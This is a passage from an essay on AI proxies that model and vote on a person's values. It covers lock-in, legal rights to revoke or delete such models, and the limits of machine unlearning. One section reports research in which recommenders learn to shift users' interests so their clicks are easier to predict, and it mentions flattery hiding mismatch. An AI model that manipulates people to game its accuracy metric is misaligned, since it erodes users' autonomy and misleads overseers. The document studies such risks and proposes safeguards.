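The direction of the errors is often the best clue to whether Ruth's values have changed. If her answers are only wavering, the proxy should be too generous about as often as too stingy. If it has voted against spending on access four times and she objected each time, her values are more likely to have changed, although a model that was biased from the start would produce the same pattern.

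A lack of objections is weak evidence that the model is still accurate. Ruth may have stopped reading the reports of its votes, or she may have started to take her opinions from them.

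## How a model can hold a person's views in place

A value model can slow down change in the person it describes. If Ruth forms her opinions partly from her proxy's votes and reports, she will keep encountering the views she gave in 2025, and the model will look accurate because her views have stopped changing. In the extreme case, called value lock-in, a system keeps a person or a society from changing values they would otherwise have changed. Mathematical models show how this could happen, and experiments show that people often accept a false account of their own opinions, at least for a while. We don't yet have a study in which an outdated model held someone's values in place for months or years.

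### From a stored answer to a lasting view

A proxy that acts on a person's old view can turn it into a public commitment the person never chose, and public commitments tend to last. After the vote against the levy, the cooperative may spend the money on the roof, and the minutes list Ruth as an opponent of the lift. To support the lift now, she has to reverse her position in front of her neighbours.

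Other people may also treat the proxy's statements as Ruth's. In a cooperative of forty flats, the treasurer might stop asking her about access. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, as a claim to be tested, that when institutions share lasting records across areas such as credit, insurance and employment, old behaviour follows people into new settings and leaves them less room to reinvent themselves.

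A stored preference can also affect what someone finds out. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five language models on 100 everyday decisions. When the assistant's memory held only neutral facts about the user, 4% to 16% of answers left out something critical. Adding one line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers raised this to between 12% and 64%, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take small children to Edinburgh by train or plane. For these, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when memory was neutral, but the added line led them to do so in 3% to 38% of answers.

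That line concerned style, but a note that Ruth puts cost first could have a similar effect. Her assistant might summarise the lift proposal by its price and leave out the neighbours who can't manage the stairs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but concedes that they could make people so comfortable with their current values that they never consider alternatives.

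### The incentive to make people predictable

A model can hold a person's views in place without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) first described a hidden incentive that can lead to this. If a company judges a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

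In a simple test, researchers had a program predict two random numbers that average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to use this. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often learned to sacrifice accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

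They found something similar in a simulated news service, where seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic. Selecting the best performers produced more accurate recommenders, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Selection didn't increase the change in interests among recommenders that were less than 60% accurate. The researchers had built the recommender's influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a different training method can make a system exploit such influence more.

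Ruth's supplier could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose it tries two versions of its proxy, and the second predicts clients' later answers better because its weekly summaries encourage them to repeat their earlier ones. If the supplier keeps whichever version scores higher, it will choose the one that keeps clients' views from changing.

### A mathematical model of the pull

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's stored model of them, and E for the values that would suit the user's current circumstances. Without the terms for social influence and random exploration, the equations are:

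change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

α is the strength of the assistant's pull towards the stored model, w is how quickly the user learns from circumstances, and λ is the assistant's learning rate. The second equation is the moving average again.

Suppose circumstances move steadily by v at each step. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, with M trailing V by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by αv/λ at every step. To keep up, the user's own learning has to cover that as well as the movement itself:

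w × lag = v + αv/λ, so lag = v(α + λ)/(λw)

With the default values α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the lag is 0.002 × 0.2/0.005 = 0.08. Without the pull, it would be 0.04, so the assistant doubles the user's delay from 20 steps to 40.

The stored model is 50 steps behind the user's circumstances but only 10 steps behind the user, so it seems nearly right to the user. The researchers call this a "trust trap". In their equations, people use an assistant less when it stops matching their own values, however badly those values fit their circumstances. With the default settings, the chance that a person uses the assistant stays at about 99.8%. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape by hiding part of the mismatch.

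The gap between the user and the stored model, v/λ, doesn't depend on α. Ruth's supplier could therefore check its model against her current answers and get the same score whether or not the model is holding her back.

The pull also slows recovery from a sudden change. In simulations of 1,000 users, recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. The figures below follow from the two equations, with w and v at their default values.

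| Pull α | Learning rate λ | Lag under steady drift | Steps for the remaining gap to halve after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 165 |

If circumstances stop changing after the shock, the user eventually catches up in every row. In these equations, lock-in is therefore a long delay unless circumstances keep changing.

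In an extended version, the assistant also filters what the user learns about the world. If half of what users take to be their circumstances comes from the stored model, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In another extension, society's norms follow people's values, so assistants that hold back changes in people's values also slow changes in the norms.

### What the result depends on

All of this is theory and simulation, with parameters that Tomašev and colleagues chose for illustration. Nobody has measured α in real users, and if it is zero, the assistant doesn't hold anyone's views in place.

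The equations also give the assistant no way to help, such as by offering a good argument or pointing out something the user has missed, so its only direct effect on the user's values is to pull them backwards. The paper proves that a weaker pull is always better under steady drift, but that conclusion is close to an assumption.

The formula assumes that circumstances keep moving in one direction, but in the simulations they wander at random and often double back. For random movement with the same step size, the equations give a typical lag of about 0.0063 without the pull and 0.0085 with it, leaving out random exploration. The pull therefore adds about a third to a lag that is much smaller than under steady movement in one direction. For someone like Ruth, whose values may wander more than they move in one direction, the pull might add less lag than the formula implies.

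Finally, the model treats E as the right destination. The researchers acknowledge that the model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as the erosion of support for human rights.

### Lock-in across a population

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a loop that involves many people and one AI system. The system learns from what people believe and repeats it to them, and they take it as independent confirmation. Everyone then counts the same evidence twice, and the system learns from their increased confidence. If a is how much the system trusts each person's beliefs and b is how much each person trusts the system's, the group becomes certain of something false when:

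number of people × a × b > 1

Trust of 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, a and b need only be slightly above 0.1. With one person and one assistant, the product of a and b must exceed 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other's belief more than its own. By this account, Ruth's proxy alone is much less likely to trap her than a system everyone consults. The proof also concerns facts with a correct answer, and questions of value may not have one.

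The researchers simulated the loop with 100 agents run by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged on a view near one extreme.

Evidence from real use is mixed. The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

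Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened and call the evidence preliminary. A newer version might attract different users or encourage different tasks. The messages also show what people typed about, which is a poor measure of what they believed.

### Defending answers one never gave

The most direct evidence that people can adopt a false account of themselves comes from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly swap a person's answer and see whether the person notices. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

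In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with 50 people choosing between AI responses. Four times per person, the page asking for their reasons showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it was wrong. Some of the reasons people gave still matched their original choice, so not everyone had fully accepted the swap.

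People notice more of the altered answers when the subject matters to them. Wu reports that participants in earlier research on moral and political attitudes, including *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, detected a third to a half of them. But in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), people detected no more than 22% of the altered answers to a political survey during a Swedish election.

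The false answers sometimes affect what people say later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when participants missed a swap, their answer on a later memory questionnaire moved towards the false version 68% of the time. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. Wu adds that the Swedish swaps shifted people's voting intentions. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. People there were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but claims only that this happened "at least momentarily".

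Ruth's proxy would repeat answers she really gave, which makes them easier to accept than the altered answers in these experiments. But she has had a year to form a new view, while the participants had little or no time between giving an answer and seeing it altered. The experiments make it plausible that α is above zero, but we can't estimate its size over a year from them.

### What assistants do to people's views and self-image

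AI systems can change people's opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They also cite Costello and colleagues, who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In the second study, the AI weakened long-held beliefs, which is the opposite of lock-in.

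One way a model may hold a person's views in place is through the person's own writing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which reports that talking to language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns, notes that people tend to remember and judge a subject in line with what they have written about it. If Ruth lets her assistant draft her emails from its model of her, she might come to believe what is in the drafts, which would keep her views close to those in the model.

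Knowing more about someone doesn't necessarily give a system more influence over them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships daily for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a survey, and a third's had neither. Personalisation made no difference to participants' confidence in their own abilities, and it didn't increase how close they felt to the chatbot or how many impossible suggestions they accepted. After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to follow the advice. But the study didn't track participants' values, and none of the stored information was old enough to be badly out of date.

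Some people revise their self-image when a system describes them. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) showed participants personality profiles that an AI system had inferred from their communications, along with the evidence. One participant decided that "the AI was right" about how talkative they were. In 99 of 411 comparisons, people settled on a rating between their own and the system's. That could be conformity, but it could also be learning, since the evidence came from things they had said.

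Others push back, such as the users of AI companions interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), who objected to personality labels based on a few remarks. One complained about a companion's outdated impression: "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." People can resist an error they notice, so Ruth is more at risk from a description that is only slightly out of date, which she has less reason to question.

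### Why some stability helps

The pull that delays a good change also delays a bad one. Suppose a neighbour runs a misleading campaign against the lift for 20 steps and then gives up. With w at 0.05 and no assistant, Ruth would move 63% of the way to the neighbour's position. With the assistant, α at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, she would move only 20% of the way. She might want this kind of help in keeping a resolution to save money or stop drinking.

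A record of old views can also make change easier. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalised language model to act as a "moral mirror". In its example, Alex values family but takes a demanding job. The system detects that she is visiting her parents less often and that career has overtaken family in her priorities over the past year. Alex can then decide whether this is the person she wants to become. Without a record, she might not notice the change, because people tend to remember their past choices in a flattering way.

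The proposal is theoretical, and Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might produce self-fulfilling prophecies. An environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might also give up on the cause. Some evidence suggests that AI-written text can point people toward who they want to become. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants read versions of their own stories that an AI system had rewritten to include new perspectives. They rated the new versions 1.29 points lower on a five-point scale for how well they represented their current selves, but felt that they came closer to the selves they aspired to be.

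### Countermeasures

Updating the model faster by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 in the default example cuts the lag from 0.08 to 0.048, but it also makes the model follow more of Ruth's inconsistency. *Prediction Is Not Memory* (2026) points out that a system can predict a short-term action correctly and still distort a lasting profile by storing it. If Ruth already repeats what her proxy tells her, a faster model will just copy the proxy's statements back from her.

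Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the pull whenever a user's values no longer suit their circumstances. In their simulation, this worked best when the assistant also learned faster. Otherwise the stored model stayed near the old values and later pulled the user back toward them. Nobody can measure how far Ruth's values are from the ones that suit her circumstances, but her supplier could use major life events as a rough trigger. After her mother moved in, for instance, the proxy could stop telling Ruth what she prefers on care, access and money.

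The supplier can also present old views as dated evidence, which leaves room for the person to have changed. For example, it can write "In May 2025 you put cost first in seven of nine questions" instead of "you put cost first". Such labels may not be enough on their own, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labelling a chatbot that always took the user's side changed what people thought of it but did not reduce its effect on them.

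It is better to ask Ruth for her view before showing her the prediction, so that the prediction can't influence her answer. This takes little effort and makes her answer better evidence of whether she has changed. Earlier reports can still influence her, though, and none of these studies tested this approach with a value model.

To reduce filtering, an assistant can work out what Ruth needs to know before it consults her profile. Cahyono had models list the essential points from the user's facts and question alone, then adapt the answer to the user. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing information than telling them not to leave things out. It also made the models less likely to choose for the user, with the share of answers that did so falling from 60% to 15% for one model.

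Some choices are better left unpersonalised. Jiang and colleagues include tests of whether an assistant can refrain from personalising, for example by not repeatedly basing recommendations on the same preference. Ruth's supplier could go further and leave out some subjects to measure how strongly the proxy holds clients' views in place. For each client, it would randomly pick subjects on which the proxy neither votes nor reports, and a year later compare how many of the client's answers had changed on those subjects and on the rest.

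One client's answers would be too few to show anything. With 200 clients each answering ten questions of each kind, if 20% of answers changed on the silent subjects and 15% on the others, the difference would be about four times its standard error, or somewhat less if each client's answers change together. That would be good evidence that the proxy was holding people in place. The supplier could also use the silent subjects to choose more fairly between versions of its proxy, since no version could raise its score there by repeating people's old views to them.

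## The person's right to correct, suspend and retire the model

People should be able to stop their proxies at any time, without giving a reason or proving that the model is wrong. The law on powers of attorney is a good guide because it lets people withdraw authority from someone who acts for them, while protecting outsiders who don't know the authority has ended. Data-protection law adds rights to see, correct and erase the data a supplier holds about them. Erasure is the hardest to carry out, because nobody can reliably remove what a trained language model has learned about one person.

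People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026) describes a case where these rights would matter. Staff at a video game media company in Shandong, China, found themselves talking to an AI model of a former colleague. The model introduced itself as the ex-employee's digital avatar and invited questions at any time. Even an employee who had agreed to this might later change their mind about the work, or about being available forever.

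### Seven powers and the objections to them

| Power | Why Ruth needs it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| See what the model holds | She can't correct a view she doesn't know it has recorded | Reading its account of her may change what she thinks |
| Correct it | One wrong entry can produce many wrong votes | She may describe the person she would like to be |
| Overrule one act | A good model can still be wrong about a particular vote | Other people may already have relied on the act |
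| Suspend it | She may need time to find out what went wrong | Her vote may go unused in the meantime |
| Limit its scope | She may trust it on repairs but not on evictions | Subjects overlap, so somebody has to judge which votes the limit covers |
| Withdraw its authority | It acts in her name only because she allows it | She may decide in a passing mood |
| Have the data deleted | Somebody could copy or restart a stored model | Deletion destroys evidence about disputed votes |

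The supplier should ask for Ruth's view before showing her the stored one, as in its routine checks. If her correction to an entry doesn't fit her recent choices, the supplier can point this out. But her own statement should decide how the proxy votes, because the proxy speaks for her.

Acting on a passing mood is a worry mainly with deletion, because nobody can restore a deleted model. If Ruth suspends the proxy in a temper on Monday and restarts it on Thursday, she misses at most a few votes, which she could have cast herself. Suspension and withdrawal should therefore take effect at once, and deletion after a short delay. A mood can also make her too trusting, so the supplier should ask her to confirm on another day before giving the proxy more power.

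### What happens to acts done before notice

In a power of attorney, one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act for them. Many US states base their law on the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model statute. Under New Hampshire's version, an agent's authority ends when the principal revokes it or when the agent dies, becomes incapacitated or resigns. If the agent is the principal's spouse, a divorce filing also ends the authority unless the document provides otherwise.

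Under Utah's version of the law, revocation has no effect on an agent or anyone else who acts in good faith without actually knowing about it, and what they do still binds the principal. Say Ruth posts a letter on Monday withdrawing her proxy's authority, the proxy votes for a new boiler on Tuesday, and the letter arrives on Wednesday. The vote would bind her.

If Ruth had instead pressed a button in the supplier's app on Monday, the supplier would have known, so the rule would no longer protect it. The treasurer, who hadn't heard, could probably still rely on the vote, and Ruth would have to seek a remedy from the supplier.

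Without such protection, a builder could never safely accept an agent's order without phoning the principal first. The rule can seem hard on Ruth, but she is also the person best placed to tell others that she has withdrawn. California goes further in protecting outsiders. Under California's *Probate Code section 4305*, an agent's sworn statement that they didn't know of a revocation when they acted is conclusive proof that the power was still in force, for acts done in good-faith reliance on that statement. The Kansas Legislature's *2012 Kansas Statutes* applied the actual-knowledge rule even to health-care decisions, where an act may be impossible to undo. The Texas provision published by FindLaw extends similar protection to authority that has been suspended rather than ended.

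Two of these laws' default rules suit a value model badly. In Utah and New Hampshire, an agent's authority continues no matter how much time has passed, unless the document says otherwise. A human agent can keep talking to the principal and learn that her views have changed, but a frozen model can't. Under Michigan's law (Michigan Legislature, 2023), signing a new power of attorney doesn't cancel an earlier one unless the new document says so. If Ruth switched suppliers under a rule like that, two proxies could have authority to cast her vote.

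The legislators plainly had human agents in mind, since software can't die, resign or get divorced. Ruth's proxy would have to get its authority from her contract with the supplier and the cooperative's rules. The contract and rules should keep the protection for people who act in good faith, but make authority expire and each new appointment replace the last. They can also shorten the period of uncertainty by requiring the cooperative's voting system to check an online register before it accepts each vote, which would let it detect a withdrawal within seconds.

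### Correcting and erasing an inferred value

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain, where Ruth lives, has its own version. Both define consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. This is similar to the rule that protects an agent's earlier acts.

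Other articles match most of the powers in the table. Article 15 lets Ruth obtain a copy of her data, and Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected or add a statement to incomplete data. Under Article 18, she can require the supplier to stop using data while it checks their accuracy. Article 17 lets her have data erased, for instance when she withdraws consent and the supplier has no other legal ground for keeping them. Erasure has exceptions, including one for data needed in legal claims. The supplier normally has a month to respond to a request.

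The supplier's model inferred from Ruth's answers that she puts cost first. Although she never said this herself, the inference is very likely to be personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his failed exam paper, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments.

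It is less clear when an inferred value is "inaccurate". The court said that accuracy depends on what the data are for. A candidate can't have a wrong exam answer corrected, because it accurately records what he knew on the day. By the same reasoning, Ruth's May 2025 answer is still an accurate record of what she said. But the entry "Ruth puts cost first" is inaccurate if the supplier uses it to vote for her in 2026 and she no longer puts cost first.

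The supplier might reply that it stores only a probability. If the model gives a 70% chance that Ruth will oppose the lift, her supporting it doesn't prove the figure wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast but a poor reason to keep voting against her wishes. Ruth can avoid the argument by withdrawing her consent, which doesn't require her to show that anything is inaccurate.

### Laws on digital replicas

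In the United States, most new laws on AI copies of people cover faces and voices. New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) voids a term in a contract for someone's services if three conditions all hold: the term lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated clearly stated terms nor a union agreement that covers replicas. A vague description is acceptable if the use fits the contract and the character of the original work. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, is similar, according to Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series*.

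According to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026), a broader Washington State law, signed in March 2026 and effective from June, added "forged digital likeness" to what nobody may use without a person's consent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* notes that the law protects everyone, famous or not, but the definition still concerns images and audio. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports that states are now turning to rules for replicas people have authorised, including requirements for legal counsel.

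Congress has not passed a federal law giving each person control over replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, would do so. A living adult could license a replica for at most ten years, in a signed document that describes the intended uses. Union agreements that address replicas would be exempt. A recording made under a licence could stay in use after the licence ended, provided the use fitted the licence's terms. This is reasonable for a finished film, but if a proxy keeps producing new opinions, ending the licence has to stop the output as well.

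The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). On 21 November, the head of the talent agency CAA was still urging Congress to pass it (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas (Trendacosta, *Tell Congress*, 2026).

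None of these laws would help Ruth much. Her proxy votes and writes reports without using her face or voice, so it could misrepresent her values for years without being a "replica" of her. A British bill planned for 9 September 2026 comes closer. Onwurah, the Member of Parliament proposing it, describes it in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* as a ban on digital twins made without the person's explicit consent. The provisional definition of a twin includes simulations of how someone thinks and lists "values and/or preferences" among a twin's characteristics, but it is so broad that it might also cover an ordinary shopping profile. Onwurah planned to use the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that seldom produces a law.

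### Telling a proxy to disobey you later

Some people want less freedom to overrule their proxy. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A Ulysses contract is an instruction of this kind. Alice asked for a small one when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food.

Psychiatry has the most practical experience with such instructions. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well states how they want to be treated in a crisis. A self-binding directive also asks doctors to give treatment even if the person refuses it at the time. Dutch law allows self-binding directives, but the person must be competent when they write one, and a court must authorise any compulsory treatment.

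Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed survey comments from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder and found that 82% favoured self-binding directives. Most of those in favour said that illness distorts their thinking. However, the respondents chose to answer an online survey, so their views may not be typical, and people who approve of a directive may feel differently when living under one.

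Trials have tested the less binding kind of advance plan. In a French trial of 394 people with severe mental illness, Tinland and colleagues (2022) offered half of them help from a peer worker in writing an advance directive. Over the next year, 27% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the others. But in an English trial of 569 people, Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) found little difference in compulsory admissions between those who had agreed a joint crisis plan with their clinicians (18%) and those who hadn't (20%). Practical support may explain part of the French result. Neither trial shows that overriding a refusal helps.

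The case for self-binding directives depends on a recognisable episode of illness that impairs judgement and then passes. If Ruth changes her mind about the lift, her present judgement is as sound as her earlier one, and she is in the position of Parfit's Russian in middle age. A proxy for a competent adult should therefore be able to delay her instructions but never refuse them. If Ruth knows that she gives money away too easily after a family quarrel, she could ask the proxy to wait seven days before acting on any new instruction to spend more than £1,000, and then to follow it if she repeats it.

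The supplier should accept a request for a delay only if it names the subject, the trigger and the length of the delay. The request should lapse after a year unless the person renews it. A delay must never apply to suspending the proxy, because a mistaken or manipulated instruction could then prevent her from stopping it.

### Delegations that expire

Liquid democracy lets each member of a group vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust. In LiquidFeedback, software that Germany's Pirate Party used, members can delegate their vote on a single issue or a whole subject area and take it back at any time. If a member votes directly, that vote replaces the delegate's. Ruth needs the same arrangement so that she can overrule one act without dismissing her proxy.

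A right to revoke doesn't help people who forget they have delegated. If 8% of a group's members want to end their delegation each year and half of them never do, about 18% of the delegations still in place after five years would be unwanted (1 − 0.96⁵). If every delegation expired after a year unless the member renewed it, the figure would stay at about 4%.

Expiry also means that some members who are happy with their delegate will forget to renew and lose their vote. Reminders reduce this problem.

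### What deleting a record leaves behind

Assistants' memory controls have given users some of these powers. In 2025, ChatGPT users could read and delete its saved notes or turn memory off, and Claude users could read and edit a summary of what it remembered. Gemini users could stop it from drawing on past conversations. ChatGPT users who wanted to remove something had to delete both the saved note and the conversation it came from, and OpenAI said that it might keep a log of deleted notes for up to 30 days.

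These controls work because the memory is separate from the language model. If Ruth's supplier deletes her interview from a document store, the proxy can no longer retrieve it. But if the supplier trained a model on the interview, deleting the file does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusted.

The sure way to remove her influence is to train the model again without her data, which can be very expensive. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result more cheaply, for example by training a model to do badly on the material it should forget, but the information often survives. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained "unlearned" models on some of the deleted facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other deleted facts. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of a model useful, the models seemed to retain about 21%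 of the targeted knowledge. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a common way to save memory.

Those experiments removed facts and passages of text. It would be harder to check whether Ruth's values had been removed from a model, because the model might predict from her age and income alone that she favours access. The law may still require the supplier to try to remove them. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

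A supplier can avoid much of this difficulty by planning for deletion from the start. It can keep Ruth's answers in a document store, or train a small separate set of parameters (an adapter) for her alone. Deleting the adapter then removes everything learned from her data, as long as the supplier never used the data to train the shared model. Keeping her data separate may reduce accuracy, since most of the accuracy in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues came from pooled ratings. Ruth should be able to decide whether her data go into a shared model, and the supplier should tell her beforehand that it may not be able to remove them.

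### Retiring Ruth's proxy

Suppose Ruth starts going to meetings again and no longer wants a proxy. The supplier can retire it in these steps:

1. **Stop.** Ruth uses a button, a phone call or a letter. The supplier cancels the proxy's access to the voting system as soon as it hears from her, and doesn't ask her to explain.
2. **Give notice.** The same day, it tells the cooperative's secretary and anyone else who deals with the proxy when its authority ended. The notice covers every earlier authorisation too, so that no old one survives.
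3. **Settle pending acts.** It sends Ruth a list of everything the proxy has begun or promised, and deals with each item as in the table below.
4. **Wait 14 days.** It locks the model and data so that nobody can use them. Ruth can restart the proxy during this time, but only by confirming on two separate days.
5. **Archive or delete.** Ruth chooses. If she wants to keep her dated answers, the supplier gives her a copy and deletes its own. An archive could matter if she later became unable to speak for herself, so she should also write down who may open it and whether anyone may ever restart the proxy.
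6. **Provide proof.** The supplier sends a dated statement of what it deleted, including backups and copies held by other companies, and of what it kept and why.

| Act | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| A vote the cooperative has already counted | It stands, and Ruth can ask for a note in the minutes that her proxy cast it |
| A vote in a ballot that is still open | The supplier withdraws it if the rules allow, and Ruth can vote herself |
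| A vote the proxy planned to cast | The supplier cancels it and tells Ruth the deadline |
| A promise to a neighbour | Ruth decides whether to keep it and tells the neighbour |

The supplier will probably need to keep a short log of how the proxy voted and when Ruth withdrew its authority, in case of a dispute. The log should leave out her interview and survey answers and have its own deletion date.

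Some of the proof is easy to check. The secretary can confirm that the voting system rejects the proxy's old credentials, and an outside auditor can look for Ruth's files and adapter on the supplier's servers, but nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. If the supplier trained a shared model on her answers, it should name that model in its statement and give the date when it will retrain the model without her data or shut it down.

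## What to do when the person can no longer revise the model

When someone dies or loses the capacity to decide, nobody can ask them whether their value model is still right. Doctors have dealt with this problem the longest, because they often have to act on a document the patient signed years ago or on what relatives think the patient would want. Most wishes about treatment are fairly stable, but a sizeable minority change, and relatives guess wrong about a third of the time. An old record is therefore useful as evidence of what the person wanted when it was made, and it should be weighed with any wishes they can still express or show. Several researchers have proposed using language models to predict patients' wishes, but nobody seems to have tested one on patients who have lost capacity.

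### How stable treatment wishes are

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that followed people's wishes about treatment over time. Of the 59 studies, 24 gave usable figures, and in 17 of those more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one. Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients were more consistent than older people without a serious illness, which is a problem for advance directives because people are often encouraged to write them while they are well.

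A newer review seems less reassuring. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. But the review counted anyone who changed an answer even once, and some studies asked as many as seven times. Suppose a patient's view on a yes-or-no question never changes, but their answers depart from it 10% of the time:

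chance of at least one change in n interviews = 1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ

This gives 18% for two interviews and 52% for seven, an average rise of about 7 percentage points per extra interview. Murali and colleagues found the same rise among the 15 better studies, and no sign that longer follow-up mattered. The estimate is rough (2 to 12 points) because there are so few studies, but the pattern suggests that much of the instability is ordinary inconsistency.

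Some changes in treatment preferences have causes other than a change in values. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to put quality of life ahead of living longer. A directive can therefore preserve a preference that came from a false belief or a low mood.

A hospital stay can have a similar effect. Researchers interviewed 401 people over 65 once a year for three years, asking whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in four serious illnesses. Eighty-eight of them spent more than 48 hours in hospital and gave an extra interview about two weeks after going home. They wanted treatment less than they had before their stay, especially resuscitation and artificial feeding. By the next annual interview, several months later, they wanted it nearly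 as much as before.

A directive signed just after a hospital stay may record a temporary dip in the patient's wish for treatment. But the patient also knows more about what treatment is like at that point, and is closer to the condition in which the directive would apply. Once the patient has lost capacity, nobody can settle which answer they would have stood by. It makes sense to record where the patient was when they answered, and to ask again after they recover, while they still have capacity.

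People seldom update their plans for future care. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this planning often becomes a single event that produces a form. Many people don't know that they can update the form, and clinicians often can't obtain forms completed elsewhere.

### How well relatives predict

If there is no directive, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions separately. The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' choices 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

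In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, Wendler says that surrogates have the most trouble with scenarios in which the patient's mental state changes radically, as in Alzheimer's disease. People are also unsure what they would want in that state, so surrogates may make some of their errors because the patient had no firm preference to predict.

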